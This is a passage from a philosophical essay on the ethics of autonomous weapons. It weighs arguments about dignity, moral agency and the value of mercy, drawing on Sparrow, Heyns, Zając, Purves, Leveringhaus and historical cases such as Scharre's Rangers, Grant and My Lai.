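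This view treats the robot as the one who kills, and Sparrow himself doubted that it is, at least until someone builds a machine that is a moral agent. If the robot is only a means, the relation holds between the officer who launches it and the people he intends to kill. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a soldier who lays a mine leaves open who will step on it. If they can stand in a respectful relation to the enemy, it is hard to see why the officer with the robot cannot.

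Sparrow noticed that the more the weapons' advocates praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the less believable it is that the machine simply carries out its commander's intention. The machine might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to come between the commander and the victim, which would also create a responsibility gap. He conceded that some of the weapons then being planned would probably have no agency.

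Sparrow's objection to those weapons rests on convention. Nagel had remarked that punching a man who insults you seems a fitting reply because, in our culture, a punch is an insult as well as an injury. Sparrow's example is the mutilation of corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is wrong because it expresses contempt. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the enemy's dead does not depend on those differences. He argued that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt in our society because it treats the victim like vermin, and he cited a survey that found strong public hostility to using robots this way.

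Defenders of the weapons reply that a man dies in the same way whether the missile comes from a manned helicopter or an autonomous aircraft. Sparrow answered that if an officer kills by means of a robot, the means is the whole system, and launching the system is a different act from firing the missile. That seems right, but the argument still depends mainly on public feeling. People who told a pollster that they disliked killer robots may have feared malfunctions rather than taken offense on the enemy's behalf. Conventions also change, and if armies used these weapons for thirty years and civilians came to see them as the safer option, using them might no longer express contempt. Sparrow accepted that his case is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he thought it strong enough to support a treaty against them, since moral campaigns had already made chemical weapons a forbidden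 means of war.

### Being treated as an object

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in his report to the UN that machines should not have power of life and death over human beings because they "lack morality and mortality", a passage quoted in Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018). His argument did not rely on convention. He later argued, in terms taken from Kant, that we may not treat a person as a thing that has only instrumental value, or none, and that an autonomous weapon makes its target "an object that has to be destroyed". The target also has no one's humanity to appeal to. A man who faces a soldier can shout or hold up a photograph of his children, and the soldier can understand the appeal, though he may still shoot. A weapon might detect the man's raised hands and hold its fire, but only because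 they match a pattern.

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has deliberated about it, because only a human being can weigh what a life is worth. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, wrote with colleagues in 2018 that whoever kills must first "truly understand the value of a human life and the significance of its loss". On this view, a killer who does not consider the victim's worth violates the victim's dignity, even if the attack is lawful.

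The Polish philosopher Maciej Zając gave the fullest reply to all three in *No Right To Mercy* (2020). He denied that a process can be arbitrary if it reliably gives the results that experts in the law of war would recommend, because such a process must be sensitive to what matters under the law. He also rejected Heyns's picture of what soldiers do, arguing that they fire at threats and, when under fire, can seldom attend to anything else about the person shooting at them. A machine has no life to protect, so it could take risks to wound or capture an enemy whom a frightened soldier would kill. He thought the comparison with vermin fails too, because nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender or treats their wounds.

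Zając replied to Docherty that few soldiers in history can have met her standard, even among those who fought well in a good cause, and that nobody could check whether they had. He argued that combatants have a right to be treated in a certain way, but not to be thought of in a certain way. The law of war already defines that treatment. It protects fighters who are out of action and forbids needless killing and suffering. If machines made armies follow these rules more often, using the machines would itself show respect for human life.

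Thought and treatment are harder to separate than this suggests. A pathologist and a vengeful soldier may make the same cuts in a body, but only the soldier desecrates it. What someone does to another person depends partly on his attitude, and criminal law reflects this by distinguishing murder from accidental killing. But this only partly supports Heyns and Docherty, because the person whose attitude counts may be the officer who sends the weapon, and he can understand what a life is worth.

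Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher whose work Zając builds on, suspected that talk of dignity obscures these arguments. Used carefully, the word refers to the inherent worth of every person, which an act violates by violating a basic right. Saying that a wrongful act was also against human dignity therefore repeats the condemnation, although it sounds like a reason for it. If a weapon kills a man who is trying to surrender, the wrong is an unlawful killing, and the word "dignity" adds nothing to it. If the man was a lawful target and the weapon used no more force than necessary, Heyns still has to say which of the man's rights it violated.

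Birnbacher asked only about the dignity of civilians, because he saw soldiers as participants who accept the risks of war. Zając objected that soldiers can be wronged in war too, for instance by treachery, so it makes sense to ask whether a machine that kills them lawfully wrongs them in some further way. On Nagel's principle, the wrong could be that nobody aimed the attack at them as persons.

### Judgment that no rulebook contains

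Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three philosophers writing in 2015, tried to locate the wrong in how a machine arrives at its decision. They wanted an objection that better engineering could never remove, and one that would not tell equally against driverless cars. Danaher, who proposed the retribution gap, set out the first of their two arguments on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015):

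1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Prominent philosophers have supported the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and held that good moral judgment does not use general principles at all, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules usually admit that seeing which rule applies takes judgment. Purves and his colleagues did not say exactly what this judgment consists of. They thought it might be practical wisdom or might require consciousness, and that a computer could have neither.

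Danaher attacked the first premise, arguing that engineers need not write the rules because a machine can learn its own from many examples. Most current AI systems are made this way, so the picture of a weapon that follows a programmer's list looks more dated now than it did in 2015. Learning from examples does not guarantee moral judgment. A system trained to sort past attacks as experts did may go wrong on the first case unlike any of those, and it may have picked up the experts' prejudices. But these are worries about reliability, which tests can address, and they do not prove that no machine could ever do the job.

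There is also a question of how much the conclusion matters. Purves and his colleagues distinguished three kinds of mistake:

- an empirical mistake gets the facts wrong, as the crew of the Vincennes did;
- a practical mistake carries out a sound decision badly, for instance too late;
- a moral mistake gives the wrong weight to what one knows.

They accepted that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Danaher imagined a choice between a soldier and a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgment, but he is slow and misreads the scene, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The machine has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. It would be odd to insist on the soldier merely because he understands morality better.

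### The soldier who obeys every rule

In response, Purves and his colleagues argued that a soldier must do the right thing for the right reasons. Just war theory has long held that a state may go to war only with a right intention, so a ruler with a just cause still does wrong if he fights for plunder. They extended this requirement to the acts of individual soldiers. Acting for a reason involves having beliefs and desires, or at least taking some fact to count in favour of what one does. On their view, a machine does neither. It produces outputs that match what a good soldier would do, but it does not hold fire *because* the person in front of it is a child.

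Purves and his colleagues' main example is a human soldier who is entirely unmoved by harm to others. He takes no pleasure in it, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it. His country is fighting a just war of self-defence, and he joins the army because he likes following orders. He kills only lawful targets and never breaks a rule. Purves and his colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about sending him into battle, even if they were sure that he would go on obeying. They argued that an autonomous weapon is like this soldier, and that adopting such weapons is like filling an army with soldiers like him.

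Zając thought the unease arose instead because nobody in real life could be sure that such a man would keep to the rules, and people cannot easily set that knowledge aside when they imagine him. Purves and his colleagues also did not say who should go in his place. It might be an idealist with a better character, who would then risk his life and perhaps his decency. Zając also distinguished the worth of an act from the credit it brings to the person who does it. The soldier deserves no praise for defending his country, but nobody would want him to stop, so his critics could at most tell him to carry on and feel differently about it.

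Armies also take people who enlist for the pay, for adventure or because their fathers did. Zając observed that there would be hardly any soldiers if only those with pure motives could fight. This is a stronger objection to the requirement that soldiers act for the right reasons than to the example of the sociopath, because a recruit who joined for the pay can still be moved by the sight of a child in the line of fire, and a sociopath cannot. Purves and his colleagues had also anticipated the complaint that every army contains a few sociopaths. They thought that foreseeing that some will get in is different from recruiting them as a matter of policy.

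A 2023 essay in Sapir, a journal of Jewish ideas, describes a real case of people deciding for reasons. In September 2003 Israeli intelligence learned that the leaders of Hamas were meeting in a three-storey building in Gaza. A bomb big enough to destroy the building would probably have killed dozens of civilians. Avi Dichter, the head of the security service, thought those deaths proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, opposed using the bomb and said he had to be able to look at himself in the mirror. Both men invoked what the Holocaust had done to their families. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon chose a smaller missile aimed at the top floor, but the meeting was on the ground floor and the Hamas leaders escaped.

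According to the essay, a machine might reach decisions as defensible as these, but nobody would have given a moral account of them before and after. This argument fits a decision that took hours and depended on proportionality, where no later discovery could settle who was right. It fits much less well when a sailor has seconds to decide whether a radar contact is a fighter.

### Whether responsibility needs empathy

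The rule-abiding sociopath raises the question of whether responsibility requires empathy, which philosophers have argued about for decades in connection with crime. Psychologists define psychopathy as a pattern of traits that includes callousness and a lack of remorse. If responsibility requires empathy, psychopaths are not responsible for what they do, and neither is any machine that lacks feeling.

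Part of the dispute is whether psychopaths understand morality at all. The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that imprisoned psychopaths failed to distinguish acts that are wrong because they hurt someone from acts that merely break a convention, such as talking in class. This suggested that they know morality only as a set of prohibitions. But the prisoners may have been condemning everything to look reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version in which they told prisoners how many of the acts were moral wrongs. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the rest, so psychopaths may know what is wrong but not care.

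Philosophers disagree about what follows if that is so. Matthew Talbert holds that a psychopath is open to blame because he treats other people's suffering as if it did not matter, and that his victims can resent this whether or not he could have felt otherwise. Gary Watson thinks that the psychopath's cruelty is truly his own, but that it makes little sense to hold him to account, because he can't recognise a moral demand as having any authority over him. Watson's view is close to Darwall's account of blame as a demand between moral equals. Jeanette Kennett notes that many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet are often very conscientious. She concludes that concern for reasons makes someone a moral agent, not the ability to feel what others feel.

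If Kennett is right, responsibility in war does not depend on empathy in the sense of shared feeling. A cold but principled officer can bear responsibility, but he must be able to see that another person's life gives him a reason to hold back. Present machines lack this capacity. They also fail Talbert's test, because a weapon has no view of its victims' suffering, not even a contemptuous one.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that useful military robots should be able to interpret and respond to blame, since they will sometimes err and have to improve. A robot that changed its conduct when people blamed it would outwardly do what blame is meant to achieve. Zając thinks this is enough for practical purposes, and that a robot that consistently protects civilians lacks the goal of protecting them only in a metaphysical sense. That sense is the one that matters for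 Watson or Darwall, because they want to know whether anyone is there to accept the blame.

### Artillery, bombers and the safer weapon

Alex Leveringhaus doubts that autonomous weapons introduce anything new here. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he argues that an officer who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants has himself decided to take life. The machine determines only which combatant dies. A soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't choose that either, and the man he kills just happened to be where the shell landed. Critics might answer that the soldier has his own life at stake and knows what a life is. But during the war over Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at the coordinates they had received and went home without seeing anyone. Leveringhaus finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of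 human life. He concludes that either all killing of this kind threatens human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

He is guessing at the pilots' state of mind, and a pilot who sees nobody can still know there are people below and refuse to fly. The comparison therefore counts less against Purves and his colleagues, who object to an agent that is *unable* to act for moral reasons, than against Docherty, who requires the killer to consider the victim's worth each time.

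Two of the three philosophers, Jenkins and Purves, later replied to Sparrow in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calling the difference he saw between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They added that if an army is permitted to send soldiers somewhere, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons instead, sending the weapons is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it. This is a serious difficulty for the view, because it would be strange to tell a family that the army, out of respect for their humanity, had chosen the method more likely to kill them.

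Sparrow had already considered a related argument, that civilians in a war zone might themselves prefer machines to badly trained and heavily armed nineteen-year-olds. He thought their agreement would be worth little, because the army obtains it by threatening them with something worse. He also rejected the comparison with how soldiers usually behave. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Both remarks are fair, and they show that a safer weapon does not make an unjust attack just, but not that an army which is going to attack anyway, and justly, respects civilians more by choosing the more dangerous means. Jenkins and Purves's argument is weaker when applied to enemy soldiers, whom Nagel's principle was meant to protect in this case and who gain nothing from fewer civilian deaths.

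Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make a newer proposal about enemy soldiers in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They accept that critics have struggled to say why it should matter whether a person or a machine kills a combatant. They suggest that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what they are taking. On this view, an officer who hands the killing to a machine breaks the terms on which his enemies became lawful targets. This would distinguish a robot from a mortar, which a person fires. It is less clear how anyone could establish that soldiers accept such terms, since many are conscripts who never agreed to anything. And if the robot is only the officer's tool, he has kept to the terms, because a human being is still the attacker.

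### How much accepted warfare the view rules out

In a note near the end of his essay, Nagel suggested that modern war may be too impersonal and too large to be an acceptable form of hostility between people. If so, anyone who took his principle as absolute would have to be a pacifist in practice. He did not pursue the idea, and he doubted that a technology dictates how people use it.

The principle rules out less than Leveringhaus suggests, because a relation in Nagel's sense does not require the attacker to see his victim. A gunner shelling an enemy battery that is firing on his town could say "It's either you or me" to its crew, even from miles away. He could not say it to people in a village he shells because guerrillas may be hiding there, and Nagel condemned such attacks in Vietnam. The principle counts against attacks of that kind, and probably against anti-personnel mines. Most states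 have already renounced these mines, though mainly because of the harm they do to civilians. Defenders of the view can accept these implications. Sparrow remarked that the comparison with robots might make people more uneasy about mines and long-range killing, but he did not treat that as a reason to drop the argument.

They cannot easily excuse the gunner and still condemn an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against the same battery for the same reason. Sparrow can do so by appealing to convention, for as long as the convention lasts. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can do so because the gunner, unlike the weapon, is able to act for moral reasons. But they count this as one consideration among others, which a large enough moral advantage could outweigh. Their example is a mine that can tell soldiers from children. It would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, whereas an ordinary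 mine does not choose at all. They still thought it would improve on the ordinary mine in telling soldiers from civilians.

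## The view that someone must be able to show mercy

A mine that could tell soldiers from children would still kill every soldier who stepped on it, including one who was lost and looking for water. A sentry might let that soldier go. Alex Leveringhaus doubts that autonomous weapons violate anyone's dignity, but he thinks they remove the possibility of such mercy, which he considers worth keeping.

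Leveringhaus holds that whoever programs an autonomous weapon has already decided to kill, so his concern in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) is with what can happen between that decision and the death. A soldier ordered to attack can look at the man in front of him and not fire, whereas the weapon will attack once it has picked out someone who fits its instructions. Leveringhaus calls this the argument from human agency, and by "human agency" he means only the ability to refuse to carry out an order.

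Leveringhaus accepts that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared while the fighting lasts, but he thinks that rights are only part of morality, and that killing someone is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. This matters more in war than elsewhere, because a soldier is a target because of his status and may die without having done anything. In the ICRC's *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017), he added that people should not always err on the side of life, since it would be wrong not to shoot a hostage taker who is threatening a small child. He asks only that whoever decides to kill should have the opportunity to reconsider.

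Leveringhaus also concedes that a pilot at 15,000 feet has little chance to change his mind, although he must still decide to press the button, and that someone supervising a fast automatic weapon may have almost none. If so, the argument counts against many weapons that armies already use. He also accepts that a soldier whom a machine kills lawfully has lost nothing he was owed, so saving enough lives could justify the loss of human agency. He concludes that his argument raises the standard of justification that defenders of autonomous weapons must meet, but does not rule the weapons out.

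The argument's scope depends on whether anyone can stop the weapon's attack once it has begun. *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cantrell, 2021) compares several governments' definitions of these weapons. The Dutch definition covers weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch, while the American one also includes weapons that an operator can override. An operator who can override the weapon can still show mercy if they are watching and have time. With the Dutch kind, an officer can show mercy by not launching the weapon, but after launch nobody can respond to something that becomes visible only at the last moment. In several of the best-known stories of mercy in war, the decision to show mercy depended on something seen that late.

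### A bather and a man holding up his trousers

Michael Walzer collected some of these stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* under the heading "naked soldiers". Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, was looking through a telescopic sight when he saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was out sniping at the enemy when a half-dressed man jumped from a trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench. But he wrote that he also held his fire partly because of the trousers, since a man holding them up is "visibly a fellow-creature".

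The laws of war allowed both men to shoot. Walzer thought that morality did too, so he regarded their refusals as acts of kindness rather than duty. Graves did not save the German by handing over the rifle, and mainly protected his own feelings. Orwell supposed that the man he spared was carrying a message to an officer. If the message mattered, Orwell's kindness would have harmed the men in his own trench.

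Walzer traced the reluctance to kill such men to soldiers' shared experience of being vulnerable. In his essay for the ICRC, Leveringhaus wonders whether such informal norms can survive when one side fights from thousands of miles away, since a drone operator and his target are no longer in the same danger. But he also points out that physical and psychological distance do not always go together. Some drone operators suffer post-traumatic stress from what they have watched, whereas Hutu killers in Rwanda in 1994 hacked to death neighbours whom they called cockroaches. An operator on another continent may well notice that a man is holding up his trousers. An unsupervised weapon might detect the trousers too, but it would not hold fire because of them unless someone had programmed it to.

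### The girl with two goats

In *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre (2018) tells a story from his service as a US Army Ranger. He served in Iraq and Afghanistan and later helped to shape the American military's guidelines on such weapons. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountaintop on the Afghan border with Pakistan, watching routes that Taliban fighters were thought to use. A farmer noticed them early in the morning, and they expected an attack. Instead, a girl of five or six came out of the village with two goats and walked slowly round them, glancing at their position. She was scouting for the Taliban, and according to Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, they could hear the chirp of a radio she was carrying.

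The Rangers let her go. Fighters then tried to creep up on the team, and some died while the others ran. A crowd of villagers larger than the team could have held off began to gather below. The day's mission was over, and Scharre radioed for help getting out.

According to Scharre, the girl was a lawful target, because the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants and go by what a person does. Passing on soldiers' positions for an imminent attack does seem to count as taking a direct part in the fighting. However, 2009 ICRC guidance adds that soldiers should use no more force than the situation requires, even against people they may lawfully attack, which would favour taking away the girl's radio if they could do so safely. Several military lawyers reject that addition.

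Morality seems to have required the team to spare her. A six-year-old cannot be responsible for helping one side in a war, and Burt (2018), reviewing the book for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reports that the soldiers had no doubt that killing her would have been wrong. Sparing her was therefore mercy only in the sense that the law permitted them to kill her. It led to the failure of their mission and put them in some danger. If her report brought the fighters up the mountain, it also led to the deaths of some of those fighters.

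Scharre told Freethink that a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl", but it would have done so only if someone had also instructed it to attack every lawful target it found. The law permitted the soldiers to shoot her but did not require it, and a robot that never fired at anyone would break none of the law's prohibitions. The example therefore supports having a person decide which lawful targets to leave alone, but it does not by itself show that the person must decide on the mountain, when the girl appears.

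### Grant at the bridge

In 2003, a missile that Ariel Sharon had chosen missed the leaders of Hamas in Gaza, and they fled by car. Sapir reports that Sharon's defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, would not let drones fire on the cars because bystanders were likely to be hurt. Mofaz held back to protect the bystanders, which also spared the men in the cars. By contrast, Ulysses S. Grant, commanding the Union armies near the end of the American Civil War, spared a fleeing enemy partly for the enemy's own sake.

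Zając takes the story from a biography of Grant. As the Confederates abandoned Richmond, their capital, in April 1865, Grant saw their soldiers crowding towards a bridge and did not bring up artillery to fire on them. In his memoirs, Grant places the scene at Petersburg, a town to the south that the Confederates were abandoning at the same time. He wrote that he "had not the heart" to turn guns on so many defeated men, and that he hoped to capture them soon.

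Soldiers who are retreating have not surrendered, so Grant was free to attack them, and it is hard to argue that he owed them their escape. Letting them go was a gift, and Grant's own men bore most of the burden, because they had to fight some of the same troops again over the following week. Zając adds that Grant worried throughout that week that the Confederates might get away and carry on as guerrillas, and that preventing this took great effort, luck and other people's decisions. Robert E. Lee surrendered six days after the scene at the bridge.

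Grant gave another reason that Zając does not mention. He was sure that Lee was trying to escape, and he wanted to pursue him at once instead of waiting for the guns. If bringing up the guns would have delayed the pursuit, his mercy disadvantaged his soldiers less than it appears. Grant wrote the memoirs twenty years later, when the war had ended well and he had reason to remember his own conduct favorably.

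### Whose risk it is

Zając regards the absence of mercy as the only argument from dignity that is really about dignity. He explains that people value mercy so highly because a soldier who pities an armed enemy is likely to treat prisoners and civilians decently, and because it may be psychologically impossible for people to keep every rule of war without ever doing more than the rules require. But he points out that machines do not have human psychology. A weapon could protect every prisoner without ever sparing a lawful target, so he thinks we should judge mercy towards lawful targets by itself.

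Zając's main objection to such mercy is that other people usually suffer for it. Grant knew the state of the whole campaign, so he could estimate the danger, and as commander he had the legal authority to expose his men to it. A private who lets an enemy machine-gunner slip away doesn't know where the man will be tomorrow, and has no right to decide that his comrades should face him. The people they are defending may also suffer if the war lasts longer. Zając concludes that when ordinary soldiers on the just side spare lawful targets, they probably do more harm than good on average.

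The American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy made a similar point about courts. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), a book he wrote with Jean Hampton, he contrasted a judge with a creditor. A creditor may let off a poor borrower because the debt is owed to her. A judge who lets off a criminal out of kindness gives away something that belongs to the public, which appointed him to see justice done. On this model, a soldier may be as generous as the creditor when he risks only himself, but if he leaves the machine-gunner alive he is closer to the judge, because he also risks other people's safety.

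This is a strong objection, but Zając's conclusion about averages depends on the war being just. He admits that mercy often made sense in the First World War, which he considers unjust on both sides. Many of the soldiers were conscripts who faced severe punishment if they refused to fight. When men on one side spared those opposite, a local truce could develop, reducing deaths on both sides. In other cases, he replies that soldiers without a just cause should not be fighting. That may be true, but they do fight, and at least one side in any war lacks a just cause. Much of the mercy soldiers show must therefore come from people whose mercy endangered no worthy aim. Unjust armies will acquire autonomous weapons too, and their enemies would then lose any mercy those armies' soldiers might have shown.

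Zając thinks that mercy is most valuable when the enemy is a child or someone whose own side forced him to fight. He calls people "slave soldiers" if they fight because of a credible threat to kill them or their families, including many Islamic State recruits and most North Korean soldiers. The more pressure a conscript is under, the stronger the reason to spare him, although Zając argues that pressure seldom justifies fighting in an unjust war and at best excuses it. But even a wholly innocent enemy may threaten someone equally innocent on the other side. If an enemy poses almost no threat, Zając suspects that the legal principle of military necessity already requires soldiers to leave him alone.

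### Whether mercy is unfair

Murphy's comparison is part of a longer argument about whether mercy can be a virtue in a judge. If a judge is lenient because two offenders really differ, for example because one was more provoked, he is judging accurately what each deserves, which seems to be simply justice. If they don't differ, he is treating like cases differently, which seems unjust to the offender who got the full sentence.

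The same point applies to war. Suppose a sniper spares a sentry who happens to be struggling with his trousers but shoots another a hundred yards away, whose life was worth just as much. A machine that attacked both would at least treat them equally. A more serious problem is that soldiers may feel pity most readily for people who resemble them. In the Second World War, American troops were much readier to take German prisoners than Japanese ones. This was partly because Japanese soldiers were unwilling to surrender, but John Dower's history *War Without Mercy* (1986) also documents how much racial hatred there was.

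But this complaint is weaker in war than in court. A guilty man is supposed to deserve his sentence, so letting him off leaves justice undone. Nobody supposes that a conscript deserves to die for being on guard duty. A soldier may kill him, but justice does not require it. If the soldier spares one sentry and shoots another, the second is no worse off because the first lived. The second would have a grievance if the soldier had refused him mercy out of contempt for his race. The remedy would then be to spare more people, and it would be perverse to treat the two equally by shooting both.

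Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, defends mercy in another way in "Equity and Mercy" (1993). She begins with Aristotle's idea of equity, which is that laws have to be general and lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so a good judge corrects the general rule to fit the case. Nussbaum argues that a judge who looks closely at how a person came to act, much as a reader follows a character in a novel, will often become more lenient because he sees the difficulties the person faced. On this account, mercy comes from noticing facts about a case that the rule does not cover, which answers much of the charge that mercy is arbitrary.

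She draws on Seneca, the Roman Stoic who wrote *De Clementia* ("On Mercy") in the mid-first century for the young emperor Nero, his former pupil. Seneca defined mercy as restraint in someone who has the power to take revenge, or as a superior's leniency in fixing an inferior's punishment. He distinguished it from pity, which he considered a weakness because people who feel pity react to the sight of suffering without considering its cause. In his view, a merciful person uses reason but is free to decide by what is fair and good instead of by a set formula. In war, he wrote, a wise ruler will let some enemies go unharmed, and will even praise them if they fought for an honourable reason such as keeping a treaty or defending their freedom.

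By Seneca's standard, Orwell's reaction to the trousers was closer to pity than to mercy, and perhaps Grant's at the bridge was too. Nussbaum's account fits the Rangers better, since they could see how young the girl was and that someone must have sent her. A sniper seldom learns an enemy's history. He may have ten seconds and a view through a telescopic sight, much less than a judge or a reader of novels has to go on. Anyone who wants to rely on mercy should also be troubled that Nero, after receiving Seneca's advice, had his mother killed and later forced Seneca to take his own life.

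### Mercy by rule

Zając's practical answer to the case of the girl is that an army can decide such cases beforehand in its rules of engagement. He assumes that any lawful autonomous weapon would have to be able to follow these rules. Where children might be fighting, commanders could order the weapon not to use lethal force against them. He thinks a machine might recognise child soldiers fairly easily because they are short. If the rules were too crude for a situation, soldiers accompanying the weapon could switch off its autonomy. Since people would still hold the higher ranks, they could show mercy by changing the rules.

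A soldier or machine that holds fire only because of such a rule is not being merciful, but the person who wrote the rule may be. A general who forbids attacks on children for their own sake, knowing that some of them will report his troops' positions, has chosen to spare people he could lawfully have killed. This is mercy even though it takes the form of a policy. Seneca was advising an emperor, who would have to show most of his mercy to people he never met.

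But a policy can spare only people in situations its author foresaw. Someone drafting rules could foresee that the Taliban might use a child, and the Rangers' experience would now make that easy. They would be less likely to list a man holding up his trousers, a sentry reading a letter aloud or two enemies carrying a piano out of a burning house. If the list grew long enough to include these, it would also include cases in which sparing the man was a mistake. Nussbaum's point about general laws applies here, and the soldiers whom Zając wants to keep near the machine are useful for the same reason. But they can help only if they notice in time that something is unusual, and the machine's output may give them no reason to suspect this.

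Mercy that follows a published rule is also easy to exploit. If a weapon never fires at anyone under a certain height, an enemy without scruples will send out more children, and the rule will have put them in danger. Human mercy follows no published rule, but an enemy can still predict it when the alternative is shooting a small child. Whoever sent the six-year-old girl up the mountain was probably counting on it, and Scharre's team did not shoot her.

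Unpredictability alone would be easy to build into a machine. An engineer could program a weapon to spare one lawful target in twenty, chosen at random. Those people would survive, as the man Orwell spared did, but they would have been chosen by lottery. Leveringhaus and Nussbaum have reason to value instead the ability to respond to features of a situation that no one had anticipated, which only looks unpredictable from a distance. A machine trained on many examples of soldiers holding their fire might acquire some of this ability. It would have to recognise the unusual features that had moved the soldiers, and an army would have to want a weapon that sometimes did not attack for reasons its commanders had not approved.

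### The machine that can afford to wait

Zając's other, more hopeful reply is one he also made against Heyns: a machine has no life to protect, so its owner can let it wait, use a non-lethal weapon or try to take the enemy prisoner. The choice between an innocent child and an innocent comrade would often disappear, because equipment would be at risk instead of the comrade.

Something like this happened with a remotely piloted aircraft near Bakhmut in May 2023. A Russian soldier alone in a trench used gestures to plead with the crew of a Ukrainian drone that had been attacking him. They stopped the attack and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender, and he followed it to their lines. A soldier at close range could hardly have taken the time to work out what he meant. The law protected him once he had made clear that he was surrendering, so the crew showed mercy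 only before that, when they decided to give him the chance. That mercy depended on people who were watching him and could change their minds.

The reply does not apply to every weapon. A munition that destroys itself when it strikes cannot take prisoners. If the enemy is firing on a town, or on soldiers a mile behind the machine, people are still at risk while the machine waits, and Zając's own point about shifting risk applies again. An army also might not want to wait, since it may lose a valuable machine or let the enemy get away.

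If waiting really would take only money or a little time, sparing the enemy may no longer be a gift. Killing a conscript is justified partly because soldiers often cannot stop him safely in any other way. If a machine can, killing him looks unnecessary, and an army that still killed him would do wrong even if the killing was lawful. So if Zając is right that machines can safely wait, using them would turn some acts of mercy into duties. Armies would then have to write those duties into the weapons' orders, because being able to wait safely does not make a machine wait.

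He also argues that if autonomous weapons work well, armies will eventually stop sending untrained conscripts or children against them because it will be futile, just as they gave up cavalry charges after the machine gun. This is too optimistic. A government that forces people to fight may not care much how many of them die. In the First World War, generals who knew what machine guns could do still sent infantry against them for years. In Ukraine, Russia has sent hastily trained men, some of them recruited from prisons, across ground under drone surveillance.

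### Refusing an order

The ability not to fire also matters when the order to fire is wrong. On 16 March 1968, Hugh Thompson was flying an observation helicopter over My Lai while American soldiers were killing the villagers. He saw bodies in a ditch and soldiers moving towards a group of people in a shelter. He landed between them, told his two crewmen to shoot the Americans if they opened fire on the villagers, and got other helicopter pilots to fly the group to safety. His crew then pulled a living child from the ditch. His reports that day helped bring about an order to stop the killing. The Army gave the three men medals for their actions thirty years later.

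Thompson did not show mercy in Leveringhaus's sense, because the villagers were civilians and the law forbade killing them. He did not refuse an order either, since nobody had told him to shoot. A few infantrymen on the ground did refuse to fire on the villagers, but most of their comrades, who were equally free to refuse, did not. This is a difficulty for the argument from human agency, because the same freedom that lets a soldier spare an enemy he may lawfully kill also lets him shoot a prisoner unlawfully. That freedom does not show whether soldiers' feelings restrain them more often than they drive them to cruelty, which is a question about how people behave.

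An autonomous weapon that reliably distinguished civilians from fighters would not have fired on the people of My Lai, whatever Lieutenant Calley wanted, unless someone had changed what it was set to target. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Cantrell quotes, does not want a machine to set aside the rules on its own, but suggests that a person might take responsibility for setting them aside if that ever seemed appropriate. Calley needed many men to carry out the massacre, and some of them balked, whereas an officer who could change the settings of a few machines might not need anyone's help.

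The loss is greater when the order is lawful but the war is not worth fighting, or when a government turns its weapons on its own people. Zając, who is otherwise unpersuaded by arguments of this kind, accepts the concern that machines would never object to an unjust war and that their complete obedience could help to preserve authoritarian rule. He insists, however, that this objection is about consequences, not dignity. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at demonstrators, and the Tsar fell within days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup. But refusal has also protected the wrong side. When rebel troops marched into Berlin in 1920 to overthrow the elected government, senior German generals refused to send their men against them.

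Refusing also requires people to know what they are taking part in. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article about autonomous weapons and systematic killing, recalls letters that the philosopher Günther Anders exchanged with a man tormented by guilt over his minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders wrote that people can now be used "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they cannot see or imagine and would not approve of if they could. A technician who loads a target description into an autonomous weapon may be in that position. An army could require three officers to agree before anyone activates the weapon, so that any one of them could refuse. But they would be deciding on a type of target across an area, whereas Thompson could see the people he landed to protect.

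## The view that the more accurate judge should decide

The view that accuracy should settle who decides starts from the interests of people like the villagers of My Lai. Its argument has four steps:

1. Civilians near a lawful target have a claim on the attacker. Of the means that are feasible for him and would achieve his aim, he should use the one least likely to kill them by mistake.
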